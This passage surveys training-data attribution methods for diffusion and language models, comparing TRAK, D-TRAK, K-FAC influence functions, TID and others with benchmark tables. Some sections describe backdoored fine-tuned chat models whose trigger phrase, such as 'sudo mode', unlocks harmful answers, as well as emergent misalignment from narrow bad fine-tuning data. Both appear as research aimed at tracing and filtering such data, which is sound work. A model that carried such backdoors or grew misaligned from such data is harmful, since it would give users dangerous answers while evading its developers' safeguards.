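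The natural query would be the log-probability of generating a particular image. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) explain that this can be calculated exactly only under special conditions, and that the calculation is hard to differentiate. They consider three substitutes: the denoising loss on the image, a standard lower bound on the log-probability (which weights the noise levels differently from the loss), and the probability of the exact sequence of noisy images that led to the result. The method also needs a curvature matrix suited to the denoising loss, and there is more than one candidate.

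### TRAK along the denoising path

Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, adapted TRAK to single steps of the denoising process, because different features of an image form at different steps. They took one generated image of a horse, restarted generation from various steps, and counted how often the result was still a horse. Steps are numbered down to 0 at the finished image, and the share of horses rose steeply between steps 650 and 500. Attribution at those steps should therefore explain why the image shows a horse, and attribution at later steps should explain details such as the horse's colour.

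For a given step, the method works as follows:

1. Compute one gradient of the denoising loss for each training image, averaged over several noise levels and draws, and project it. TRAK's derivation might seem to require a gradient for every output value, of which even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072. But a training image affects the parameters only through its loss, so one gradient is enough.
2. Let the network estimate the finished image from the current noisy one in a single jump.
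3. Add fresh noise to this estimate, at the level of the current step, and use the denoising loss on the result as the query.
4. Project the query's gradient, apply the TRAK formula and average over many checkpoints.

On CIFAR-10 and on MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs, only this method predicted the outputs of retrained models along the whole path. Georgiev and colleagues also removed the 200 to 1,000 highest-ranked training images for a sample, retrained the model without them, and used the retrained model only between steps 400 and 300. This changed the generated images more than removing the images most similar to the sample did. However, these tests compared the method only with similarity in pixels and similarity according to CLIP.

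Near the end of the path, the most harmful training images increasingly resembled the generated one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that once the generated image is sure to show a horse, no training image can change that, so the most harmful images are those that differ in details such as colour.

Even at a single step, one score can mix several features. *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a watercolour dog, where one training image may have contributed the dog and another the style. Its method compares the network's internal activations with and without a given feature in the prompt. The paper reports the share of top-ranked images that have the feature, which does not test whether those images caused it to appear in the generated image.

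### D-TRAK's unexpected advantage

In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues applied TRAK to finished images and tried replacing the denoising loss with other functions when computing the gradients. They called the result D-TRAK. The table shows the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for generated images on CIFAR-2, here a set of 5,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. In every row, the attribution method is used to predict the denoising loss of the retrained models.

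| Function used for the gradients | 10 noise levels | 100 noise levels | 1,000 noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising loss (TRAK) | 0.051 | 0.121 | 0.155 |
| Lower bound on the log-probability | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.058 |
| Squared length of the prediction, ‖ε_θ‖² | 0.162 | 0.226 | 0.239 |
| Average of the prediction's entries | 0.168 | 0.208 | 0.215 |

The gradients of the prediction's squared length predict changes in the denoising loss better than the gradients of the loss itself, even though the squared length does not involve the true noise. The advantage held on larger datasets and for Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on paintings with LoRA. With a single trained model, D-TRAK had a higher LDS with 10 noise levels than TRAK had with 100, while needing about a tenth of the computation. When Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 CIFAR-2 images that each method ranked highest, retrained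 the model, and regenerated the pictures from the same random seed, the median pixel distance from the originals was 8.97 for D-TRAK and 5.90 for TRAK.

They offered a partial explanation. The two gradients are

∇L = average of 2(ε_θ − ε)ᵀ∇ε_θ and ∇‖ε_θ‖² = average of 2ε_θᵀ∇ε_θ.

If the true noise at some pixel is 1 and the network predicts 0.9, the factor multiplying ∇ε_θ is −0.2 for the loss and 1.8 for the squared prediction. Subtracting the true noise may therefore cancel most of the information about how the prediction depends on the parameters. To test this, Zheng and colleagues varied the relative weights of ε_θ and ε in the factor. The LDS was lowest when the weights were equal, as in the denoising loss, and rose when either weight was larger, even when the factor contained only the true noise. They had no theory that predicted this, but noted that the gradient of the loss had also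 done worse than the gradient of log(p/(1 − p)) in the original TRAK experiments, even at predicting the loss.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, argue against comparing models by their loss. The loss measures the distance between a prediction and the true noise, so two different models can have the same loss. If the true noise is 1 and removing a training image moves the prediction from 0.8 to 1.2, the loss is 0.04 both times. The squared prediction does change, from 0.64 to 1.44, but it also reduces the whole prediction to one number and can miss other changes. If the predictions at two pixels change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the squared length stays at 1. Their method, DAS, therefore starts from the squared difference between the predictions made with and without the training image. They report a higher LDS than D-TRAK on several datasets.

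Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that some of D-TRAK's advantage could instead come from the curvature matrix. TRAK and D-TRAK build this matrix from the same gradients that they use for the scores, so changing the function they differentiate also changes the matrix.

### K-FAC influence functions for the denoising loss

Mlodozeniec and colleagues kept the standard influence formula and replaced the curvature matrix. The denoising loss is a squared error, so its Gauss-Newton matrix is

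G = 2 × average over images, noise levels and draws of JᵀJ,

where J holds the derivatives of the network's prediction with respect to the parameters. The true noise does not appear in it. Earlier methods for diffusion models had used the average outer product of the loss gradients, the empirical Fisher. That matrix equals the Hessian only if exp(−L) is linear in the parameters, whereas G requires only the network's prediction to be linear.

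J is too large to compute because each image has thousands of output values. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead estimate G from gradients with artificial targets, which they draw from a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction. This is similar to how K-FAC uses sampled labels for a classifier. K-FAC also makes it practical to invert G, and correcting the eigenvalues with EK-FAC notably improved the results. Versions of K-FAC for layers that share weights across positions cover the convolutions and attention layers in diffusion models, although Kwon and colleagues had doubted that K-FAC would apply to such architectures.

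The method compresses the gradients so that it can score many queries in one pass. The low-rank compression that Grosse and colleagues used for language models worked much worse here than storing each number with fewer bits, probably because diffusion gradients are not close to low rank.

The method had a higher LDS than TRAK in every setting tested, and a higher LDS than D-TRAK when the query was the denoising loss. On both CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10, retraining without the 2% or 10% of training images it ranked highest raised the loss on the generated images more than retraining without the other methods' top-ranked images. It was also less sensitive to damping. Any sufficiently small value worked reasonably well, while TRAK and D-TRAK often failed with too little damping.

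Mlodozeniec and colleagues nevertheless raise three doubts about the approach. The first is about the functions used in place of the log-probability. Gradients of the denoising loss predicted changes in the lower bound better than gradients of the lower bound itself did. More generally, the loss at a high noise level was a good substitute for the loss at a lower one, and sometimes gave a better LDS than the loss at the correct level. So a better-justified curvature matrix does not resolve the puzzle of D-TRAK, where the wrong function predicts better than the right one.

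They also found that influence functions predict that removing groups of images will often lower the loss on a generated image, although removal nearly always raises the loss in practice. With enough training data, the probability of a generated image hardly depended on which half of the data they removed. An attribution method can still rank training images in that case, but the effects it ranks are small. They consider the estimates not yet accurate enough for copyright disputes, where the size of the effect matters.

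### Unlearning the generated image

A rival approach makes the model forget a generated image q and measures how much the loss on each training image z changes. It relies on the symmetry of influence. The influence of z on the loss on q is −∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z), which stays the same when q and z are swapped. Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues proposed this approach in 2024, in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*. A later method of this type, MUCS, appeared in 2026.

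Unlearning needs only forward passes on the training images, not their gradients. But Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* that each query requires its own fine-tuning run and pass over the training set. With 50,000 training images and 32 noise draws for each, that is 1.6 million forward passes per query, and none of the work can be reused for the next query.

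### TID and TIDE

Liu and colleagues start, like DAS, from the change in the model's prediction. Let q_t be the generated image with noise added, F_θ the network's output, and θ′ the parameters after retraining without z. The influence of z is

average over noise levels and draws of ‖F_θ(q_t) − F_θ′(q_t)‖².

The definition also applies to newer variants of diffusion models, which predict the clean image or a mixture of image and noise. To avoid retraining, their method TID (Training-data Influence via score Discrepancy) replaces the output with the sum of its entries. If g is the gradient of that sum and G the average of g gᵀ, a Newton step gives a score proportional to

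average of [g(q)ᵀ G⁻¹ g(z)]².

TID approximates G with K-FAC, rescales the gradients to equal length within each layer, and adds the same noise to the query and the training images. Squaring removes the sign, so a high score indicates that a training image matters, but not whether it made the result more or less likely.

The sum of the entries is D-TRAK's "average" function multiplied by a constant. It has the same weakness that Lin and colleagues saw in the squared length, since both stay at 1 when the output changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The case for using the sum is therefore mostly experimental.

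To test TID, Liu and colleagues generated 20 images, removed the top 2% of training images for each, and retrained from scratch. Together, the removed images made up 21% to 33% of the training set. They regenerated the 20 images from the same starting noise and measured their similarity to the originals. The table shows how well this similarity separates each method's removals from random ones, where 0.5 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect separation. Each value is an average over four similarity measures and six runs.

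| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS (unlearning) | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

TID did best on MS-COCO and on ArtBench-10, a set of paintings. MUCS was ahead on CIFAR-10, but only by about one standard error. The comparison doesn't include the method most similar to TID, the K-FAC influence function of Mlodozeniec and colleagues.

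Liu and colleagues tested some of TID's components on CIFAR-10. Replacing the summed output with the denoising loss lowered TID's score from 0.835 to 0.757. The loss therefore does worse with K-FAC curvature as well, which suggests that D-TRAK's advantage does not come only from how TRAK builds the matrix. Using the squared output gave 0.814, which is within the margin of error of the summed output's score. Drawing separate noise for each image lowered the score to 0.758, about as much as using the loss did.

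Sampling artificial targets for the curvature matrix, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend, lowered the score to 0.792. Liu and colleagues call their own matrix an empirical Fisher, but it contains no true noise. It is the Gauss-Newton matrix for a model whose only output is the sum, so the result is weaker evidence against the Gauss-Newton approach than the name "empirical Fisher" implies.

TID still has to compute gradients for the whole training set whenever new queries arrive. Storing them instead would take about a petabyte for CIFAR-10. TIDE (TID Embeddings) avoids this with a small network of 3.2 million parameters that takes the diffusion model's internal activations as input and produces 768 numbers per image. Liu and colleagues trained it to reproduce TID's rankings within batches of training images, giving the top ranks the most weight. For generated images, TIDE's rankings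 correlated with TID's at 0.86 to 0.89.

After a one-off preparation of 4 to 10 hours on one H100 processor, a query takes a few forward passes and a search through stored vectors. This requires 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation per query than TID and takes milliseconds, less time than generating the image. However, each TIDE network works only for the model and dataset it was trained on.

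### Attribution without the model

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, use neither gradients nor activations. Their method relies on the fact that the best possible denoiser for a finite training set has an exact formula. Its estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of the training images, in which image z has a weight proportional to

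exp(−‖x_t − √ᾱ_t z‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ_t))).

For example, if ᾱ_t is 0.5 and the squared distances to two training images are 1 and 3, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

A network that matched this formula would not generalise beyond its training images. But if a network computes each pixel from only a small neighbourhood around it, in the same way at every position, the same formula holds for small patches, which can come from anywhere in any training image. Zhao and colleagues compute these patch weights for the generated image at five noise levels. For each location, they add up the weights of the 100 best-matching patches in a training image, then sum over all locations to get that image's score. The patches also show which parts of the training image matched.

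For generated images, the method's LDS was 0.159 on CIFAR-2, 0.074 on CIFAR-10 and 0.139 on CelebA, a set of portraits. D-TRAK scored 0.188, 0.111 and 0.168 on the same datasets, and CLIP similarity scored at most 0.04. These D-TRAK scores match those of the version with 10 noise levels. With 100 levels, D-TRAK reaches 0.257 on CIFAR-2 and 0.161 on CIFAR-10.

The patch method and D-TRAK were closer in the removal tests. When Zhao and colleagues removed the 1,000 images each method ranked highest and retrained the model, the median pixel distance was 8.43 on CIFAR-2 and 14.38 on CelebA for the patch method, compared with 7.68 and 13.18 for D-TRAK. By CLIP similarity, D-TRAK's removals changed the images slightly more. D-TRAK had also reached pixel distances of 8.97 and 15.07 in earlier tests by Zheng and colleagues, which used 100 noise levels. The patch method therefore roughly matches D-TRAK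 but does not clearly beat it.

The patch method gives the same scores for every model trained on the same data. If it does nearly as well as D-TRAK in removal tests, good results in those tests must depend largely on a relation between the image and the data that is the same across models. This fits the finding that, with enough data, a generated image is about equally probable whichever half of the data the model was trained on. On MS-COCO, D-TRAK also barely beat plain CLIP similarity. A good result in a removal test is therefore weak evidence that a method has traced how a particular model learned, unless the method clearly beats a comparison of the images alone.

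The patch method may be good enough for someone who has access to a commercial generator's training images but not its parameters. It cannot explain why two models trained on the same images behave differently. Zhao and colleagues tested it only on images of up to 64 × 64 pixels, without text prompts. They chose the patch sizes by LDS, which required retrained models.

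## How the methods compare on language models

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) requires a hundred or more training runs, which is rarely practical for a large language model. Researchers can instead check the effect of one further training step, as in the tests of TrackStar and LoRIF, or of a short window of training, as with MAGIC, but neither covers a full run. Most comparisons therefore use small models, or training data in which the researchers know in advance which examples should matter.

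| Test | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted facts: fine-tune on invented facts and look for the documents that state them | The method finds where the model learned a fact | How it would do on knowledge from pretraining |
| Controlled corpus: pretrain with and without one kind of text | The method finds a kind of text that the model needed | Whether each high-ranking example mattered |
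| Matching labels: look for training examples of the same class as the query | The method finds related examples | Whether those examples caused the answer |
| Removal: delete the top-ranked examples and retrain | The deleted group mattered | Which of its members mattered |

### Poor results on fine-tuned chat models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested whether influence functions could find training examples with matching labels, and got mostly poor results. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA and set three tasks. The first task was to trace a harmful answer to 20 harmful examples among harmless ones. Adding those 20 raised the share of harmful requests that Llama2 answered from 0.24% to about 90%, so they clearly mattered as a group. The second task was to trace an answer to training examples of the same class,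 such as the same emotion or the same grammatical transformation. The third task was to find training examples with the same backdoor, a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode" that unlocks harmful answers.

For Llama2, the table shows how often each method's top-ranked example was of the right kind. RepSim, the last method, compares the model's internal activations on the two texts and uses no gradients.

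| Task | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammatical transformations | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
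| Backdoor, five triggers | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

With 20 harmful examples in 250, a random choice would be right 8% of the time. The dot product was right only 0.1% of the time, so it systematically favoured harmless examples, possibly because it does not correct for gradient length. RepSim found fewer of the harmful examples than its top choices suggest. In the same test, only 51% of its top 20 examples were harmful for Llama2, and 16% for Mistral.

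Li and colleagues propose three causes for the failure, the first of which is error in the inverse-curvature product. They argue that the curvature matrix of a large model has low rank, so (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ and the formula reduces to a dot product. Low rank is not enough for this, because the training gradients lie in the directions that have curvature. Along a direction with curvature 9λ, for example, the correct multiplier is 0.1/λ rather than 1/λ. The three gradient methods may instead have given similar scores because DataInf and LiSSA can both come close to a dot product, depending on the spread of the curvature and the solver's settings. EK-FAC and ASTRA, which Li and colleagues did not test, estimate the inverse more accurately.

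The second proposed cause is that the model may not have converged. The accuracy of the gradient methods fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint, while RepSim's stayed high. The Gauss-Newton form of the influence formula does not require a converged model, and SOURCE follows the training run, so both address this problem at least in principle.

Li and colleagues consider the third cause the most fundamental. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data changed its safety. They conclude that changes in parameters do not reliably reflect changes in behaviour. This is a good argument against measuring influence by how far the parameters move, but the influence formula multiplies the movement by the query gradient, so two movements of equal length can have very different scores.

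### Planted facts and the choice of loss

Matching labels cannot show whether the top-ranked examples caused the answer. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so that the source of each answer was certain. They used LoRA adapters with 129.9 million parameters. In one task, a made-up function always returns the same made-up token. The documents that teach this come in seven styles, from tutorials to test suites, and none contains the query's wording, "The output of … is". In the other task, a rule assigns everyday objects to one of two queues by a single property, and the queries describe new objects in new words.

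A harder version of the function task adds distractors, which are one-line documents that copy the query's wording and end in the correct answer token but are about a different function. There are 50 facts with 10 documents each, so a method ranks 500 documents for each of 200 queries. The score, called recall, is the share of the N documents teaching a fact that the method ranks in its top N. Random ranking scores 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

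The table shows recall averaged over different values of N, up to 50. Each cell gives the result with the method's usual scoring, then with a revised scoring that the next paragraphs explain.

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.99 | 0.04 / 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.06 / 1.00 | 0.19 / 0.55 |
| TracIn | 0.21 / 1.00 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.35 |
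| TRAK, one model | 0.36 / 0.37 | 0.00 / 0.24 | 0.03 / 0.03 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 / 0.96 | 0.03 / 0.13 | 0.07 / 0.32 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| RepSim | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

With the usual scoring, EK-FAC did far better than the dot product on the function task, so curvature can matter a lot in a LoRA fine-tune of this kind. RepSim, which was clearly the best method in the tests by Li and colleagues, did very badly. It compares texts by their activations, which probably works well when a query resembles the training examples of its class. Here the query's format was new. When Yu and colleagues added distractors in that format, RepSim ranked essentially all of a query's distractors above the documents that taught the fact.

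Repeating a fact across more documents also lowered recall. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall on the function task fell from 0.88 to 0.07 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. TRAK did poorly partly because its projection was too short. Lengthening the projection from 4,000 to 126,976 numbers raised TRAK's average recall from 0.36 to 0.76.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how the methods combine the tokens of a document. Only a few tokens state the fact, and cross-entropy gives those tokens little weight once the model has learned them. As in TRAK's derivation, the cross-entropy gradient is the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token. At a probability of 0.99, that factor is 0.01. The revised scoring removes the factor by using the negative log-odds as the loss, then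 averages only the ten highest token scores in each document. TRAK and the full version of TracIn do not give token scores, so only their loss changes.

The two changes work best together. With distractors and 50 documents per fact, keeping the top ten tokens raised the dot product's recall from 0.01 to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. For the six methods to which both changes applied, the average gain over all three tasks ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the dot product.

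Part of the gain comes from removing a bias toward short documents. The usual score averages over tokens, and a distractor has about 12 tokens while a real document has about 250. Summing the log-odds scores of all tokens, without selecting any, already gave a recall of 0.85 for the dot product and 0.99 for EK-FAC. A version of TracIn that gives token scores reached 0.99 with distractors, compared with 0.06 for the full version.

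With the revised scoring, the function tasks are too easy to separate the best methods. On the routing rules, EK-FAC kept a clear lead, although none of the gradient methods did well. EK-FAC also seems sensitive to the number of facts. With the usual scoring and 10 documents per fact, its recall on the function task fell from 0.67 with 50 facts to 0.22 with 100. The comparison is less informative about TrackStar because it ran without its optimiser correction or query gradients in its curvature matrix. Yu and colleagues also used the empirical Fisher for all their curvature matrices.

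On one A100 GPU, scoring 500 documents for 200 queries took about 20 minutes with TRAK and about three hours each with EK-FAC, TracIn and SOURCE. BM25 took seconds without a GPU.

### Text search and retraining

BM25, which compares only words, found nearly all the right documents in these tests. Each invented function has a unique name that appears in both the query and its documents, and each routing rule has its own property words. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that such words provide a shortcut and call for tests without one.

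Their removal test gives a very different ranking. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on 1.56 million examples built from Wikipedia sentences, as Park and colleagues had done for TRAK, and chose 50 facts that the model had learned. They then used each method to select 11,522 examples to remove, the same as the number of examples labelled as stating one of the 50 facts. The drop in accuracy is measured in percentage points, relative to models retrained with nothing removed.

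| Examples removed | Drop, usual loss | Drop, log-odds loss | Share of labelled examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked highest by EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 17% / 27% |
| Ranked highest by TRAK | 8 | 40 | 13% / 24% |
| Ranked highest by dot product | 7 | 22 | 8% / 17% |
| Ranked highest by BM25 | 15 | – | 76% |
| All labelled examples | 9 | – | 100% |

Deleting every example that states the chosen facts reduced accuracy on them less than deleting the examples selected with EK-FAC, most of which do not state the facts. The earlier tests of TRAK and TrackStar had similar results. The model evidently learned a general pattern of answering from some of the deleted examples, because accuracy on other facts of the same kind also fell, by 8 to 15 points with the log-odds loss. Accuracy on the chosen facts still fell about three times as much.

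The removal test is especially important for the log-odds loss, because that loss departs from the derivation of the influence function. Training minimises cross-entropy, so a document that the model already predicts confidently has a small gradient, and giving it slightly more weight would hardly change the parameters. The log-odds score may instead reflect what the model learned from the document earlier in training. The new loss helped all three gradient methods, while selecting the top ten tokens made little further difference. For TRAK, the new loss amounts to dropping the factor 1 − p. That factor had raised TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2, so the best loss may depend on the task.

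TRAK's drop of 8 points with the usual loss is far below the 34% that Park and colleagues reported. Park and colleagues used an ensemble of ten models, while Yu and colleagues used one. Park and colleagues also measured the drop from 100%, but models retrained with new seeds and no examples removed answered only 86% of the facts correctly. Some of the drop they reported may therefore have come from the change of seed.

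### Influential examples without the target property

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset is simpler than pretraining, where the evidence for a fact or a grammatical rule can take many forms. *Under the Influence* describes a test on GPT-2 models pretrained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers trained each model again without the sentences that show a certain property. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, then checked whether the ten highest-ranked training examples for each query came from the removed sentences.

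They studied four grammatical properties, including reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", and negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that require a negation. To isolate each property, they ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself".

For the largest model, up to 86% of the top ten examples had the target property for sentences such as "There are few cars". The share was at most 51% for negative polarity items and for the word order of questions, and 30% for reflexives. Many of the remaining examples were indirectly related to the property. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". *Under the Influence* cites independent support from Dai and colleagues, who found that removing influential sentences without the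 target construction lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences.

Facts were harder to isolate because the models could often learn them from other text. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four points. Among the facts that passed the check, at most 35% of the top ten examples counted as direct evidence. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 19% of K-FAC's top ten examples mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22%, including some examples already counted in those two groups. They probably ranked highly because dividing gradients by their length favours very short texts with a matching name.

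K-FAC was the most reliable approximation. It did best on all four grammatical properties and came close to TrackStar, the best method, on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. The researchers used plain K-FAC on compressed gradients because correcting the eigenvalues did not clearly help. Hong and colleagues, however, had found that the correction raised the LDS in tiny networks. BM25 found reflexives perfectly, since matching the word "himself" was enough, and equalled the best gradient method on questions. It did worse than the best gradient method on the other two grammatical properties and on facts.

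These results come from one training run per dataset and from rankings of a sample of about five million sentences. They show that the kind of text that was removed mattered as a whole, and that the methods find some of it. The researchers did not retrain without the top-ranked sentences, so the evidence does not show that individual sentences had the effects their scores imply.

### Answer format and the choice of query

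Both the distractors and the short fragments suggest that gradient methods can respond more to a text's form than to its meaning. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated form from meaning by rewriting the questions from each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats. The benchmarks cover trivia, reading, mathematics, science and code. The formats fall into three classes: judgments such as true or false, a choice among four options, and structured text in JSON.

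They computed gradients for 64 examples in each of the resulting 35 datasets and, for every pair of datasets, averaged the cosine similarity between their gradients. Individual gradients are noisy, which pushes the average toward zero, so they divided it by √(c_A c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average similarities within each dataset. For example, if the average between two datasets is 0.04 and the average within each is 0.1, the corrected similarity is 0.4.

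Different benchmarks in the same format class had a corrected similarity of about 0.4, compared with about zero for the same benchmark in two different format classes. Both results held for eight models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, and at checkpoints throughout pretraining and later training.

The same bias appears in published selections of training data. LESS selected examples for three benchmarks from a pool that contained none of the benchmarks' own data. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selected examples as in the pool. For BBH, which calls for written reasoning, step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common, and for TyDi QA, short answers were 1.9 times as common.

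As Kim and colleagues point out, training on answers in the right format often improves a benchmark score, so the bias toward format is not necessarily an error. A high similarity may correctly predict a benefit, but their result is evidence against interpreting it as a shared skill. They tested only gradient similarity, without the inverse curvature, and compared whole datasets. Their result therefore does not show how strongly format affects EK-FAC, or whether a gradient method can identify the source of a specific fact among documents in the same format.

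One way to reduce the dependence on wording is to change the query. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the log-probability of an answer with the strength of a concept inside the model. They represent the concept by a direction v in the activations of one layer, for example a direction that becomes more active when a model behaves maliciously. If a(x, θ) is the vector of activations on a text x, the query is

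f(θ) = vᵀ a(x, θ),

and the rest of the influence formula stays the same. Kowal and colleagues compute it with EK-FAC.

Concept Influence was tested on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or false medical advice, starts to behave badly in general. Half of each fine-tuning dataset was harmless and half was bad. The researchers ranked the examples, retrained without the highest-ranked ones, and had another language model rate how "evil" the answers were. For Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence reduced this trait more than a standard influence function did on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of the examples could make a model behave worse than training on all of them. When the trait was sycophancy, a simpler method did best on two of the four datasets.

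Changing the query does not save time. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and the standard influence function 1,161, not counting the time to fit the curvature matrix. Kowal and colleagues derive faster versions by simplifying the formula:

1. Replace the inverse curvature with the identity matrix and ignore how the activations depend on the parameters. The score becomes −vᵀ∇ₐL(z), which measures whether lowering the loss on z pushes the activations toward v.
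2. Replace the gradient with the difference between the activations on the training answer and those on the model's own answer to the same prompt. This "projection difference" took 142 seconds.
3. Leave out the model's own answer. This "vector filter" is just vᵀa(z), and took 57 seconds.

The vector filter worked best on a real dataset of conversations with an assistant. A model trained on the safest 5% of the data had an "evil" score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for a model trained on all of it. Both scored 67 on a benchmark for following instructions. However, the vector filter sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and the gradient methods were more reliable in that case. The vector filter measures whether an example expresses the concept, so it can miss examples that produce the trait indirectly, such as wrong arithmetic answers, which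 look nothing like malicious text.

Concept Influence also requires the user to know which concept to look for. It can help find data that strengthens a known trait, but it does not explain why a model gave a particular answer.

### Groups of examples

Filtering a dataset removes or adds many examples at once, but most methods still score the group by adding up individual scores, which ignores redundancy. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, currently 0, and the query is the loss ½(θ − 1)², currently 0.5. Adding either of two duplicate examples would raise θ by 0.5. The slope of the loss is −1, so the predicted effect is −0.5 for each example and −1 for the pair. The loss can fall by only 0.5, because it reaches zero at θ = 1. For removal, the sum underestimates the effect. If deleting either of two examples lowers θ by 0.5, deleting both lowers θ to −1 and raises the loss by 1.5, but the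 predicted rise is only 1.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct this by including the curvature of the query. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ̂), and let u_S be the sum of these vectors over a group S. The predicted effect of removing the group is

(1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ u_S + (1/(2N²)) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S,

where H_f is the Hessian of the query. The first term is the usual sum of scores. The second splits into one term uᵢᵀ H_f uⱼ for every pair of examples, which is positive when the two affect the query in similar ways. In the example with one parameter, it adds 0.5 to the prediction, which makes it exact for both addition and removal.

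In logistic regression with a loss as the query, the term for two examples with similar inputs is positive if their labels agree and negative if they differ. Adding two similar examples with the same label therefore lowers the loss less than the sum of their scores implies. If the labels differ, adding the pair lowers the loss more than the sum implies, because the pair constrains where the boundary can lie.

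The formula still assumes that the parameter changes from individual examples add up to the change from the whole group. It therefore cannot correct the group error in the three-point regression. The query there was θ itself, which has no curvature, so the new term is zero. An earlier second-order method corrects the parameter change instead, but Heo and colleagues argue that this is unstable for neural networks, whose optimum may not move smoothly as the examples' weights change.

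The interaction term substantially improved the rank correlation between the estimated group effects and the true effects measured by retraining. This held for all six combinations of dataset and model tested, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9.

To select training data, they build the group one example at a time. At each step they add the candidate with the lowest value of

−(1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ uᵢ + (1/N²) u_Sᵀ H_f uᵢ + (1/(2N²)) uᵢᵀ H_f uᵢ,

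where S is the group so far and f is a loss. The first term favours examples that lower the loss, and the second penalises overlap with those already in the group. On small classifiers, ordinary influence scores selected examples from only a few classes and did worse than random selection, while the new method chose about as varied a set as random selection did.

For instruction tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, the method beat earlier influence-based and similarity-based selection on five of seven tasks. Standard influence scores again did worse than random selection. These results are good evidence that redundancy harms selection by individual scores, but weaker evidence that the estimated interactions are accurate at this scale, because other ways of avoiding near-duplicates might bring a similar benefit.
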